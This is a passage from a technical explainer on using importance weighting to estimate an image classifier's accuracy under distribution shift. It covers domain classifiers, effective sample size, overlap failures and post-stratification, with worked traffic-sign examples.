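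Covariate shift guarantees stable loss when z is the whole image, because the image fixes the model's prediction and the label probabilities have not changed. Label shift guarantees it when z is the class, because the distribution of images within each class is the same in the test data and in real use, so the model misclassifies the same share of them. For the weights based on lighting in the traffic sign example, stable loss means the model is right on 95% of daylight images and 75% of night images in both the test data and real use. If customers' night images also show more rain, and rain makes signs harder to read, the condition fails and the corrected score is too high.

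For the melanoma classifier, importance weighting gives one of the two earlier error estimates, depending on the choice of z. If z is the class, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for melanomas and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for moles, and the estimated error is 12%, as under label shift. If z is dark or light, the weights are 0.84/0.6 = 1.4 for dark and 0.16/0.4 = 0.4 for light, and the estimated error is 23%, as under covariate shift. Overlap holds in both cases, so stable loss is the only assumption that might fail.

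A more detailed summary z tends to make stable loss more plausible and overlap less plausible. At one extreme, if z is the image together with its label, stable loss holds automatically, but computing the weights requires target labels. At the other, if z is the same for every image, all the weights are 1, and assuming stable loss means assuming that the raw test score was already correct.

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *MANDOLINE*, prove that z only needs to contain the properties of an image that both change between source and target and matter to the task. Leaving one of these out generally biases the estimate. Including a property that changes but is irrelevant to the task can also do serious damage. In their example, one feature has no effect on the model's performance but is always positive in the source and always negative in the target. No source point could then occur in the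 target, so every weight is zero and so is the estimate. If the developer is estimating the error rate, the model would appear perfect. A dashboard camera that prints a date in the corner of each picture could have the same effect on weights that compare whole images.

### What weighting costs in precision

The weighted average is right on average over many possible test sets, but a single test set gives a less precise answer than before. With 1,000 test images, the raw score has a standard error of 0.8 points around the wrong value of 93%. The plain weighted mean, which adds up weight times correctness and divides by 1,000, has a standard error of 2.9 points around the right value of 87%. Its variance is

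[source mean of (w × correctness)² − (target accuracy)²] / n,

which in the example is (1.58 − 0.757)/1,000. The squares matter because a few heavily weighted images can dominate the first term. If the test set has fewer than about 210 images, the raw score has the smaller mean squared error despite its six-point bias.

Most of the extra variance comes from chance variation in the number of night images in the test set, not from how well the model reads signs. Suppose 110 of the 1,000 images were taken at night, rather than the expected 100, and the model is right on exactly 95% of the daylight images and 75% of the night ones. The plain weighted mean is then 89.4%. The estimated accuracy goes up even though the test set contains more of the difficult images, because the weights now add up to 1,033 and the formula still divides by 1,000.

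The usual remedy, self-normalisation, divides by the sum of the weights. It gives 86.5% on the same test set. The estimate can no longer exceed 100%, and the developer needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor. Owen's lecture slides, *Monte Carlo* (2018), give the approximate variance as the source mean of w² × (loss − target error)², divided by n. For the sign classifier this is 0.345/1,000, which gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points.

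Self-normalisation introduces a bias, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error, which shrinks as 1/√n. In the example, the bias raises the estimated accuracy by about 0.016 points, which is negligible. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn that the bias can be far from negligible in small samples.

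### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is meant to express the loss of precision as a number of images. It is the number of equally weighted images that would give about the same precision as the weighted sample, and the standard formula is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

When the weights are exact and the test set is large, the effective sample size is close to n divided by the mean of w² over the source distribution. In the sign example, that mean is 0.9 × (2/3)² + 0.1 × 4² = 0.4 + 1.6 = 2, so 1,000 test images have an effective sample size of about 500.

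A random sample of 500 target images would estimate an accuracy of 87% with a standard error of 1.5 points. The self-normalised estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, about the same as a random sample of 330 images would give. The formula is too optimistic because it leaves out the model's errors. Owen derives it by treating the weights as fixed and every outcome as equally variable, but notes that the outcomes are linked to the weights. The sign classifier's results vary most on night images, which also have the largest weights.

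Elvira and colleagues examine each approximation behind the formula and conclude that it is hard to justify even as a rough approximation. The derivation drops the target covariance between the weight and the squared deviation of the loss from its mean. For the sign classifier, this term is 0.118 and the part that the formula keeps is 0.226, which together make up the 0.345 in the variance.

They also object that the formula can never give less than 1 or more than n. A weighted sample can be worth more than n target images if it contains extra examples that are hard to predict. If half of the sign test set showed night, 1,000 weighted images would be worth about 1,090 random target images, but the formula would give 960. The lower limit is more dangerous, because the formula gives an effective size of at least 1 even if the estimate has infinite variance.

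### The variance bound and a case of infinite variance

Since the loss is never more than 1, the mean of w² × loss² is at most the mean of w². *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) relates the mean of w² to the Rényi divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another: the mean equals 2 to the power of the divergence of order 2. In the sign example, this divergence is therefore 1.

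This first bound is crude for an accurate model, which has a loss of 0 on most images. Cortes and colleagues prove a more general one. For target error R and any α of at least 1,

source mean of w² × loss² ≤ d × R^(1 − 1/α), where d = [Σ t(z)^(α+1) / s(z)^α]^(1/α).

With α = 1, the right side is the mean squared weight, which is 2 for the sign classifier. With α = 2, the right side falls to 0.93. As α grows, it approaches the largest weight times the target error, 4 × 0.13 = 0.52. The true value is 0.42. A low error rate therefore limits the variance, provided that no weight is extremely large. The researchers also derive a guarantee for a fixed model with bounded weights. With 1,000 images, the sign classifier's true error is, with 95% probability, at most about 12 percentage points above the weighted estimate. The usual normal approximation gives a limit of about 3 points, but that limit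 is not guaranteed to hold for a finite test set.

Weights often have no upper limit. For example, if source and target are normal distributions with the same variance and slightly different means, the weight grows without bound in one tail. This does little harm by itself, because the huge weights belong to points that almost never occur in either distribution. For a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, the example in the 2012 notes, the mean squared weight is only 1.0025. But mean squared weights multiply across independent features. A shift of half a standard deviation in each of 20 features gives a mean squared weight of 148, which reduces the effective size of a 1,000-image test set to about 7. This is one reason to weight on a short summary instead of on everything a network extracts from an image.

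Weighting works much less well when the target is more spread out than the source. Suppose z is a single number, such as a standardised measure of brightness, with a normal distribution of variance 1 in the source, and the target has the same mean but variance v. For v below 2, the mean squared weight is 1/√(v(2 − v)), which is 1.15 at v = 1.5 and 7.1 at v = 1.99. For v of 2 or more, it is infinite. The weighted estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is also infinite unless the model's errors become rare enough in the tails. At v = 2, a source image four standard deviations from the mean has a weight of 39, and one six standard deviations away has a weight of about 5,700. Most test sets contain no images this extreme, so their weights don't reveal the problem.

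The weights can cause problems even when v is below 2. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) shows that the higher moments of the weights do not exist whenever the target variance exceeds the source variance. At v = 1.5, the mean squared weight is finite but the mean cubed weight is not, so the usual confidence interval is unreliable in samples of ordinary size. Cortes and colleagues calculate that when the target has ten times the standard deviation of the source, the most extreme of n source points has a weight of order n^0.99, so a few points outweigh all the others.

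In the reverse case, where the target is narrower than the source and has the same mean, the weights are bounded. A developer who does not yet know where a model will be used is therefore better off collecting test images under a wider range of conditions than customers are likely to meet.

### Clipping and control variates

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself, which removes the large weights that self-normalisation leaves in place. The table compares the options for the sign classifier with 1,000 test images. The last column is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random error.

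| Estimate of accuracy | Average value (%) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test score | 93 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Plain weighted mean of correctness | 87 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 100% minus plain weighted mean of loss | 87 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Self-normalised | 87 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Weights clipped at 2, then self-normalised | 90 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Control variate | 87 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

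Clipping the night weight from 4 to 2 reduces the random error by about a third but moves the estimate three points towards the raw score. With 1,000 images, this raises the total error. With 100 images, the random error of the self-normalised estimate is 5.9 points, and clipping lowers the total error to about 5.0. The best limit therefore depends on the size of the test set and on how the model performs on the clipped images, which the developer has little data about.

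Cortes and colleagues tried clipping when training classifiers on artificial data. It made no difference until they clipped the largest 1% of the weights, and then the classifiers got worse. Replacing each weight with the average of the weights close to it in size worked better. The researchers expect clipping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors.

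A control variate reduces the variance without this kind of bias. It is a quantity that rises and falls with the estimate and whose true average is known. The weights themselves qualify, because their source average is exactly 1 when overlap holds. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) uses the estimate

mean(w × loss) − β × (mean(w) − 1),

where the best β is the covariance of w × loss with w, divided by the variance of w. This multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weighted loss and the weight. The same formula works with correctness in place of loss. For the sign classifier, β is then 0.71 and the correlation is 0.78, so the control variate removes 61% of the variance of the plain weighted mean. In the test set with 110 night images, it takes 0.71 × 3.3 points off the 89.4% and returns 87.0%. With only two values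 of z, the result is the same as measuring accuracy separately by day and by night and combining the two figures in the target's proportions. Self-normalisation makes nearly the same correction, with the target accuracy of 0.87 in place of the best β.

A developer has to estimate β from the same test images, which brings back a bias of order 1/n. The weights must also have the right scale, because the correction is zero if someone has already rescaled them to average 1 over the test set. A control variate also cannot make up for a source that is too narrow. In the 2017 paper's example with normal distributions, the variance still grows without limit as the source narrows, though more slowly. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) later used the same control variate with weights computed from an adapted model's features.

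### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Developers with few labelled images often use cross-validation instead of a separate test set. They split the images into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. Under covariate shift, the average score estimates the error on the source rather than the target.

In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed multiplying each training loss by its importance weight, and found that this leads to the best available model as the sample grows, but can be unstable. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) corrected the cross-validation score by weighting each held-out loss in the same way. They proved that if each held-out part contains a single example, the expected value of the weighted score is exactly the target error of a model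 trained on n − 1 examples. The proof works for any loss, including the right-or-wrong loss used for accuracy, and for any kind of model or training method. It assumes covariate shift and weights that are finite and known.

One test of the method used an artificial regression problem with 150 training points. The source distribution was normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target distribution was normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. Cross-validation was used to choose how strongly to weight the training loss, from not at all to fully. Over 1,000 repetitions, the chosen models had an average target error of 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. Choosing by the true target error gave 0.069. The mean squared weight is about 15, so the 150 points had an effective sample size of about 10. That was enough to choose between settings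 whose errors differed severalfold, but not necessarily enough to estimate the chosen model's error precisely.

### When some target images have no counterpart in the test set

If overlap fails, the calculation still produces an estimate. Suppose that 10% of the images in use show signs partly covered by snow, that the test set has no such images, and that the model reads 40% of them correctly. The other 90% are daylight and night images in the same 60 to 40 ratio as before.

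| | Daylight | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test set | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of images in use | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Weight | 0.6 | 3.6 | none |
| Accuracy of the model | 95% | 75% | 40% |

Target accuracy is 0.54 × 95 + 0.36 × 75 + 0.1 × 40 = 82.3%. The plain weighted mean of correctness omits the last term, which covers snow, and gives 78.3%. That would be the true accuracy if the model misread every sign in snow. The plain weighted mean of the loss is 11.7%, which implies an accuracy of 88.3% and so counts every sign in snow as read correctly. The self-normalised estimate is 78.3/0.9 = 87%, which is the model's accuracy outside snow and doesn't depend on how it performs in snow.

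The weights average about 0.9 over the test set when they should average 1, which is a warning sign. With exact weights and 1,000 images, this gap is more than three times its standard error. Self-normalisation removes the warning sign by rescaling the weights to average 1, and the effective sample size is still 500.

Source images that cannot occur in the target are a smaller problem. Studio photographs of signs get a weight of zero, so they do not bias the estimate, but the developer has wasted effort labelling them.

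A few snowy images in the source restore overlap but don't make the estimate reliable. If they make up 0.1% of the source, each has a weight of 100. A test set of 1,000 images will contain one on average, and whether the model classifies that sign correctly changes the plain weighted mean by ten points. In 37% of such test sets, there will be no snowy images. The true effective size is now about 86, but a developer whose test set contains no snow will still calculate about 500.

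## Estimating the weights from images

The developers of the sign classifier knew their weights because they knew how much their customers drive at night. Usually a developer has only labelled images from the source and unlabelled images from the target, and must use them to estimate the weight w(x) = t(x)/s(x), which is how much more common each image x is in the target than in the source. The densities t(x) and s(x) are both unknown.

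Estimating the two densities separately and then dividing rarely works. Density estimation is hard when the data have many dimensions, as *Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2009) notes, and division makes the errors worse. Where s(x) is close to zero, a small error in it causes a large error in the weight. The standard methods therefore fit the ratio directly, using only the images. The developer needs the labels only later, to compute the model's loss on each image and multiply it by the weight.

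### The domain classifier

A common way to estimate the ratio is to train a second model, called a domain classifier, to tell source images from target images. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pool the two collections and mark each image with 0 if it came from the source and 1 if it came from the target.
2. Train a classifier on part of the pool to output d(x), the probability that image x came from the target. The usual choice is logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.
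3. Run the classifier on source images that it did not train on, and convert each output into a weight with the formula below.
4. Put the weights into the weighted average of the model's correctness, normally with self-normalisation.

If the classifier trained on n_s source images and n_t target images, the formula is

w(x) = (n_s / n_t) × d(x) / (1 − d(x)).

If we pool n_t target images and n_s source images, then by Bayes' rule the odds that an image x came from the target are n_t t(x) / (n_s s(x)), where t and s are the target and source densities. Multiplying these odds by n_s/n_t gives the importance weight t(x)/s(x).

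Suppose the developers of the sign classifier pool 1,000 test images (source) with 4,000 unlabelled images from customers (target). The pool holds 900 source and 2,400 target images taken by day, and 100 source and 1,600 target images taken at night. A domain classifier that uses only the lighting should give a daylight image a probability of 2,400/3,300 = 0.727 of being a target image, and a night image 1,600/1,700 = 0.941. The corresponding odds are 2.67 and 16. Dividing them by four, because the pool has four times as many target images as source images, gives weights of 0.67 and 4, as before.

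The weights depend on the exact probabilities, and a classifier can assign images to the right collection very often but still get the probabilities wrong. If it gave night images a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.94, their weight would be 8.1, and the self-normalised estimate of accuracy would fall from 87% to 83.5%.

The third step uses held-out images because a large network can memorise its training set. Liu and He (2024) demonstrated this in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with three artificial datasets drawn at random from a single photo collection. With 10,000 images in each and no random image alterations during training, their network learned to identify the correct dataset for every training image. On new images it was right a third of the time, no better than chance. The true weight of every image was 1, but weights computed on the training images would have been close to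 zero. In Mandoline, Chen and colleagues avoid this by splitting the source data, learning the weights on one part and estimating the model's performance on the other.

### Three ways to fit the weights without a classifier

Kernel mean matching chooses the weights that make the source look like the target on average. Let φ(x) be a list of features of image x. The method minimises

‖ (1/n_s) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − (1/n_t) Σ φ(x_j) ‖²,

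where i runs over the source images and j over the target images. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, give the usual constraints: each weight lies between 0 and a limit B, and the average weight is within a small tolerance of 1. If φ records only whether an image shows night, the weighted share of night images has to reach 40%, which again requires weights of 4 and 0.67. In practice φ is a very long or infinite list that nobody writes out. A kernel, a function that scores how alike two images are, supplies all the products of features that the minimisation needs. The method rewards weight on source images that resemble many target images and penalises heavy weights on source images that resemble one another. It returns one number per source image, and has no formula for images that arrive later.

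The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, does fit a function w(x). Multiplying the source density by this function should give the target density. KLIEP measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the target average of log[t(x) / (w(x)s(x))]. Only one part of that average depends on w, so minimising the divergence amounts to

maximising the target mean of log w(x), subject to a source mean of w(x) equal to 1.

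In the log-linear version that Chen and colleagues build on, w(x) is proportional to exp(δ·φ(x)), where δ is a list of coefficients, and the objective becomes the target mean of δ·φ(x) minus the logarithm of the source mean of exp(δ·φ(x)). Setting its derivative to zero gives the weighted source features the same means as the target features, so this version also matches means. The developer can choose settings such as the kernel width by cross-validation, an advantage that Sugiyama et al. stress in the KLIEP paper.

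Least-squares importance fitting minimises the average squared error of the weights themselves. If r(x) is the fitted weight and w(x) the true one, the source mean of ½(r − w)² expands into three terms. The one in w² does not depend on r. The source mean of r × w is the target mean of r, by the same cancellation that makes importance weighting work. What remains is

½ × source mean of r(x)² − target mean of r(x),

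which the developer can calculate from the two collections without knowing w. If r is a weighted sum of fixed functions, this is a quadratic in the coefficients and easy to minimise, though some fitted weights can come out negative unless the developer forbids it.

All four methods return weights of 0.67 and 4 when the only input is day or night and the samples are large. When the input is a whole photograph, the weights depend on the model or the kernel. Fang and colleagues measured the error of kernel mean matching on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, after making two of the ten classes 100 times rarer than the others. The true weights were about 0.8 for images of common classes and 80 for images of rare ones. Using raw images and a balanced sample of only 100 target images, the method produced weights with a mean absolute error of 1.10 and a root mean squared error of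 10.2. Judging by the class ratios, giving every image a weight of 1 would have produced errors of about 0.4 and 4.

### When the domain classifier is too good

If a domain classifier recognises every source image with certainty, as it can when each has a date printed in the corner, d(x) and the weight are 0 for all of them. The plain weighted mean is then zero, whatever the model's accuracy, and self-normalisation divides zero by zero. Real classifiers give tiny outputs rather than exact zeros, so self-normalisation returns a plausible number, but that number is the model's accuracy on the few source images that the domain classifier found hardest to identify as such.

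Weighting fails well before a classifier can separate the source and target images perfectly. If the two collections are the same size and a domain classifier tells them apart with accuracy a, where a is at least 75%, the effective sample size is at most 2(1 − a) times the size of the test set. This is because the few source images that the classifier mistakes for target images must represent nearly the whole target. In the sign example, a classifier can reach only 65% accuracy from light alone, and the effective sample size is half the size of the test set. One network was 98.5% accurate at identifying which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from. At that accuracy, the effective sample size would be at most 3% of the test set.

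The true figure can be far lower than this ceiling. Consider a network that describes each image with 2,048 numbers, as the widely used ResNet-50 does. Suppose that these features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that each has a mean 0.1 higher in the target than in the source. Nobody would notice such a shift in a plot of any one feature. For a normal feature whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, the mean squared weight is exp(δ²), here 1.01. Independent features multiply, so for all of them together it is

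exp(2,048 × 0.1²) = exp(20.48) ≈ 800 million.

Even with exact weights, and so no estimation error, a test set of a billion labelled images would have an effective size of one or two. The small differences between features add up to a shift of 4.5 standard deviations along one direction, so the best possible domain classifier is right 98.8% of the time. Half of the target images lie beyond a point that only three in a million source images reach. For the effective size to be half the size of the test set, the shift in each feature would have to be below 0.02 standard deviations.

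As with the rare snowy images, a test set of 1,000 would contain none of the images with the largest weights, so the effective size calculated from it would be too high.

### How easily networks tell image collections apart

In 2011 the computer vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 research datasets an image came from, a task they called Name That Dataset. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

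Liu and He repeated the experiment with much larger and more varied collections. Their main test used YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the web) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). They trained a network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the right collection for 84.7% of the test images. Twenty researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% on the same task. Liu and He then tried all 20 combinations of three collections from a pool of six. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the combinations and lowest, at 62.8%, for one in which two collections came from Common Crawl.

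An accuracy of 84.7% in telling three collections apart does not by itself rule out weighting. But all three are broad samples of the web, and a company's test images will often differ more from its customers' camera images than these collections differ from one another. Liu and He also found that accuracy rose with the number of training images per collection, from 72.4% with 10,000 to 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million. A domain classifier trained from scratch on a few thousand images may therefore miss much of the difference between source and target. Its weights would then look moderate, and the effective sample size large, because the classifier had learned too little.

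Researchers disagree about which differences the networks detect. Liu and He suspected traces of image processing, such as the marks left by JPEG compression, and tried to destroy them by degrading every image before training and testing. Accuracy was still 78.1% with strong blur, 75.1% with strong noise and 68.4% after they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the networks do not rely mainly on such traces.

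Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that earlier work overlooked image size. The collections contain images of different original resolutions, and resizing them all to the same size leaves patterns that depend on the original. They trained three networks to tell the same three collections apart, then showed them computer-generated textures with no content. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, each network assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. When they shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the standard 224 by 224, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. When they trained the networks only on the difference between each image and a resized copy of it, accuracy rose to about 89%.

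The table compares results for YFCC, CC and DataComp. Three of its rows use networks that learned from images without labels. Two of these use DINOv2, which learned to give different crops of one image the same features, and the third uses MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

| How the collection was identified | Accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3 | |
| Twenty researchers | 45.4 | Liu and He |
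| Automatic grouping of DINOv2 features into three clusters | 47.0 | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 66.9 | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
| Network with only 7,000 parameters | 72.4 | Liu and He |
| Linear classifier on MAE features | 76.2 | Liu and He |
| Full-size network | 84.7 | Liu and He |

Saleknia and Sabokrou take the low figure for clusters as evidence that the collections barely differ in content. The experiments on resolution are convincing, but this inference is weaker. Clustering groups images by their largest differences, so it can miss that two collections hold the same kinds of picture in very different proportions. In the sign example, clustering would produce a day cluster and a night cluster, each with both source and target images, although the right weights are 0.67 and 4. The linear classifier, which can detect differences in proportions,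 reached 66.9% on the same DINOv2 features, though some of that may still come from resolution.

The dispute matters for estimating accuracy because a slight difference in image processing can ruin the weights without affecting the model's accuracy. Suppose the sign classifier's developers saved their test images with light JPEG compression, customers' cameras compress more heavily, and the classifier reads signs equally well in both. Target accuracy is still 87%, and weights based on lighting alone would still recover it. But a domain classifier given whole images learns to recognise the compression, and every weight goes to zero. If heavy compression blurred the signs, the domain classifier would be just as accurate, but the sign classifier's error would rise. High domain-classifier accuracy is therefore a reason to distrust the weighted estimate, but it doesn't show how much the model's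 error has changed, or in which direction.

Developers can reduce the problem by resizing and compressing both collections in the same way before training the domain classifier. The 68% to 72% that remained after two rounds of resizing suggests that this helps only partly. The processing also removes fine detail that may matter to the task.

### Overlap in high dimensions

The dimension example assumes normal, independent features, but a similar problem affects other distributions. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied it in causal inference, where researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. Treated people correspond to target images, untreated people to source images, and their recorded traits to image features. Adjusting for more traits leaves fewer hidden differences between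 the groups but makes overlap less plausible, which is the same trade-off as in the choice of z.

D'Amour and colleagues consider strict overlap, which requires the probability d(x) to stay between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. It follows at once that no domain classifier can be right more than a share 1 − η of the time. Their main theorem limits how far the feature means can differ. For weighting a test set, only the upper limit on the weights matters, and the theorem then gives

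average difference in means ≤ √(λ(B − 1)/p),

where B is the largest weight, p is the number of features and λ is the largest variance of the source features along any direction, which is 1 for independent features with a standard deviation of 1. If no weight exceeds 9, a single feature can differ by up to 2.8 standard deviations between source and target. With 2,048 independent features, the average difference can be at most 0.06.

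So if the weights are bounded over a long list of independent features, the source and target must be almost identical in nearly all of them. D'Amour and colleagues point out that for normally distributed features, strict overlap holds only if the source and target distributions are the same.

Correlation between features can relax the limit. If all 2,048 features rose and fell together, λ would be 2,048 and the bound would return to 2.8 standard deviations. The features of real networks are correlated, so the 800 million in the example is not a forecast for any particular network. But correlation can also make the weights more extreme. If two features are nearly equal in every source image and differ slightly in every target image, that small difference is enough to separate the two sets of images.

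Analysts often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means discarding the data where d(x) is too close to 0 or 1. If the best domain classifier has accuracy a, the share of the pooled data with d(x) between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − a)/η. With an accuracy of 98.5% and η = 0.1, trimming would discard at least 85% of the images. The estimate would then describe the model's accuracy only on target images that resemble the test set, which the developer had least reason to worry about.

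### The density chasm

The ratio also becomes hard to learn when source and target are far apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. A domain classifier can separate two very different collections almost perfectly even with a poor estimate of the ratio, so further training does little to improve the estimate. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates this with two bell-shaped distributions in ten dimensions, where the loss becomes flatter around the correct answer as the distributions grow more different.

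Rhodes and colleagues found that the problem appears when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. The divergence here is the average natural logarithm of the weight over target images, and nats are its unit. The threshold is a rule of thumb. In their own example, the divergence of a very narrow normal distribution from a broad one was only about 13 nats, but the estimate from 10,000 samples of each was still far from the truth. The number of samples had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly.

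Their remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets, for instance by mixing each source example with a random target example in gradually changing proportions. A classifier then learns the density ratio between each pair of neighbours in the chain. This task is harder to get right by luck, so it is more informative. Multiplying these ratios gives the ratio between the source and target densities, because the intermediate densities cancel. In the illustration, this telescoping estimate was more accurate with 100 samples than the single classifier was with 100,000. On artificial, normally distributed data with 320 dimensions, it stayed accurate up to 80 nats.

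Rhodes and colleagues tested the method on simple images. On grids of handwritten characters, it correctly estimated a divergence of about 35 nats. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it learned an image model that produced much more coherent digits than a single ratio did when both started from simple random noise. They did not use the ratios to correct a classifier's test score. Later methods address the same problem with different loss functions and optimisers, or by training one classifier to distinguish more than two distributions, as in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023).

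More accurate density ratios would not make the weighted test score reliable in the dimension example. The divergence there is about 10 nats, half of Rhodes and colleagues' threshold, so an ordinary domain classifier might learn the weights well. Even with perfect weights, though, the effective sample size would be one or two images per billion. Telescoping can improve the estimate of how rare the relevant source images are, but it does not add more of them to the test set.

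### Weighting on frozen network features

Most practical attempts replace the image with the features a trained network computes from it. The network is frozen, meaning its parameters do not change while the weights are learned. A domain classifier can then be a simple logistic regression on a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which trains in minutes and needs far fewer images than a full network. Frozen features can also leave out some irrelevant traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou chose DINOv2 because training on different crops makes its features less likely to encode resolution. But they also cite evidence that image networks encode JPEG compression and camera model along with content. Linear classifiers on frozen features were still right for two thirds to three quarters of the images in the table.

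Training studies provide some indirect evidence that features work better than pixels. Fang and colleagues mislabelled 40% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used kernel mean matching and 1,000 correctly labelled images to give the mislabelled ones less weight. The trained classifier reached 44.3% accuracy with weights computed on the raw data and 65.6% with weights computed on frozen features. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the figures were 10.6% and 11.7%, so features hardly helped. These accuracies do not show how well the weights would correct a test score. Weights based on the model's loss gave higher accuracy still, but calculating the loss on target images requires their labels.

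Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, judged it extremely difficult even to approximate the joint distribution of pixels, and so did not try to compute weights from them. Vo changed the proportions of cats to dogs and cars to trucks, so that the weights could be calculated from counts. The experiment shows little about those weights, because the models scored about 50% on a two-class task with or without them.

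Weighting on features instead of images can make the exact weights less variable only if the features discard information. Fang and colleagues prove that if the original data can be reconstructed exactly from the features, the weights on the features equal the weights on the data. The weights may then be easier to fit, but their mean square is unchanged. When several images share the same features, their common weight is the average of their individual weights over the source. Averaging cannot increase the mean square, so discarding information never makes the exact weights more variable. It can also restore overlap if the discarded information is a compression trace.

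Weighting by features also requires the model to do equally well on source and target images with the same features, which is the stable-loss condition for any summary z. This condition can fail even when covariate shift holds for the images themselves. Suppose the features record light but not rain, and the sign classifier is right on 80% of dry night images and 30% of rainy ones. If 10% of the night images in the test set show rain, its accuracy at night is 75%, as before. If half of the customers' night images show rain, its accuracy at night is 55%, and target accuracy is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 55 = 79%. Weights on these features would still give 87%. Neither the features nor the effective sample size, which would be half of the test set, would reveal the eight-point error.

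Weights based on the features of the model under test can still fail, though these features seem safer because the model's predictions depend on nothing else. Information missing from the features cannot change a prediction, but it can change how often the prediction is right. For example, if a classifier's features do not distinguish a dim sign banning left turns from a dim sign banning right turns, it gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them. Its error on such images depends on how common each sign is, and the weights cannot correct for a change in that mix because both signs have the same features. The same problem affects weights based on the features of an adapted model. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers without assuming a particular type of shift, but its method requires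 two small sets of target images with different, known proportions of positives as supervision.

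## Weighting by recorded attributes instead of pixels

Weights computed from pixels or network features can fail because of differences unrelated to the task, such as image compression. A developer can avoid this by weighting only on a few attributes that seem likely to affect the model, such as light, rain or blur. The weights then depend on a handful of proportions that anyone can check by looking at images. However, the estimate depends on choosing the right attributes and recording them correctly.

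### Post-stratification

Survey statisticians call the basic method post-stratification. The developer divides the labelled test images into groups by attribute, measures the model's accuracy in each group, and averages the results in the target's proportions:

estimated target accuracy = Σ W_k × A_k,

where W_k is the share of target images in group k and A_k is the model's accuracy on the test images in that group. This amounts to giving every test image in a group the same importance weight, so for the sign classifier it gives 87%, as before.

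Like any importance weighting, the method requires overlap and stable loss. Stable loss here means that the model is equally accurate on source and target images in the same group. Goldman and Tsotsos note that weighting works best when accuracy differs between groups but varies little within them, because weighting cannot remove bias in how the collector picked images within a group.

Finer groups make stable loss more plausible but leave fewer images in each. In the earlier example where rain made signs harder to read at night, weighting on light alone gave 87% when the true figure was 79%. Recording rain as well produces three groups in a test set of 1,000 images:

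| Group | Test images | Share of target | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 900 | 60% | 95% | 0.67 |
| Dry night | 90 | 20% | 80% | 2.2 |
| Rainy night | 10 | 20% | 30% | 20 |

The estimate is now 0.6 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 79%, which is correct on average. But its standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.0 points, and about 90% of the variance comes from the ten rainy images. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* (Wu, 2022) suggests about five groups for small or moderate samples, with at least 30 units in each. That advice is for groups formed from estimated selection probabilities, but groups with too few images cause the same problem here. Ten yes-or-no attributes would create 1,024 groups, more than a test set of 1,000 images could fill.

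### Mandoline

In their Mandoline framework, Chen and colleagues showed that weights need only cover properties that both change and matter. The framework is designed to use several imperfect attributes at once. The user writes attribute functions that each return yes or no for every image. A function can be a short program or look up a label that came with the data.

Chen and colleagues sort the properties of an image into four kinds. For the sign classifier, light is a relevant property that the developers have recorded, because it changes between source and target and affects accuracy. Rain is a hidden property if it also changes and affects accuracy but nobody recorded it. A date printed in the corner changes without affecting accuracy, so the developers should leave it out. They can also leave out the height of signposts if it is the same in source and target. Any shift fits this scheme,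 since a user could call the whole image hidden, so the scheme is useful only if the user has good reason to think that little is hidden.

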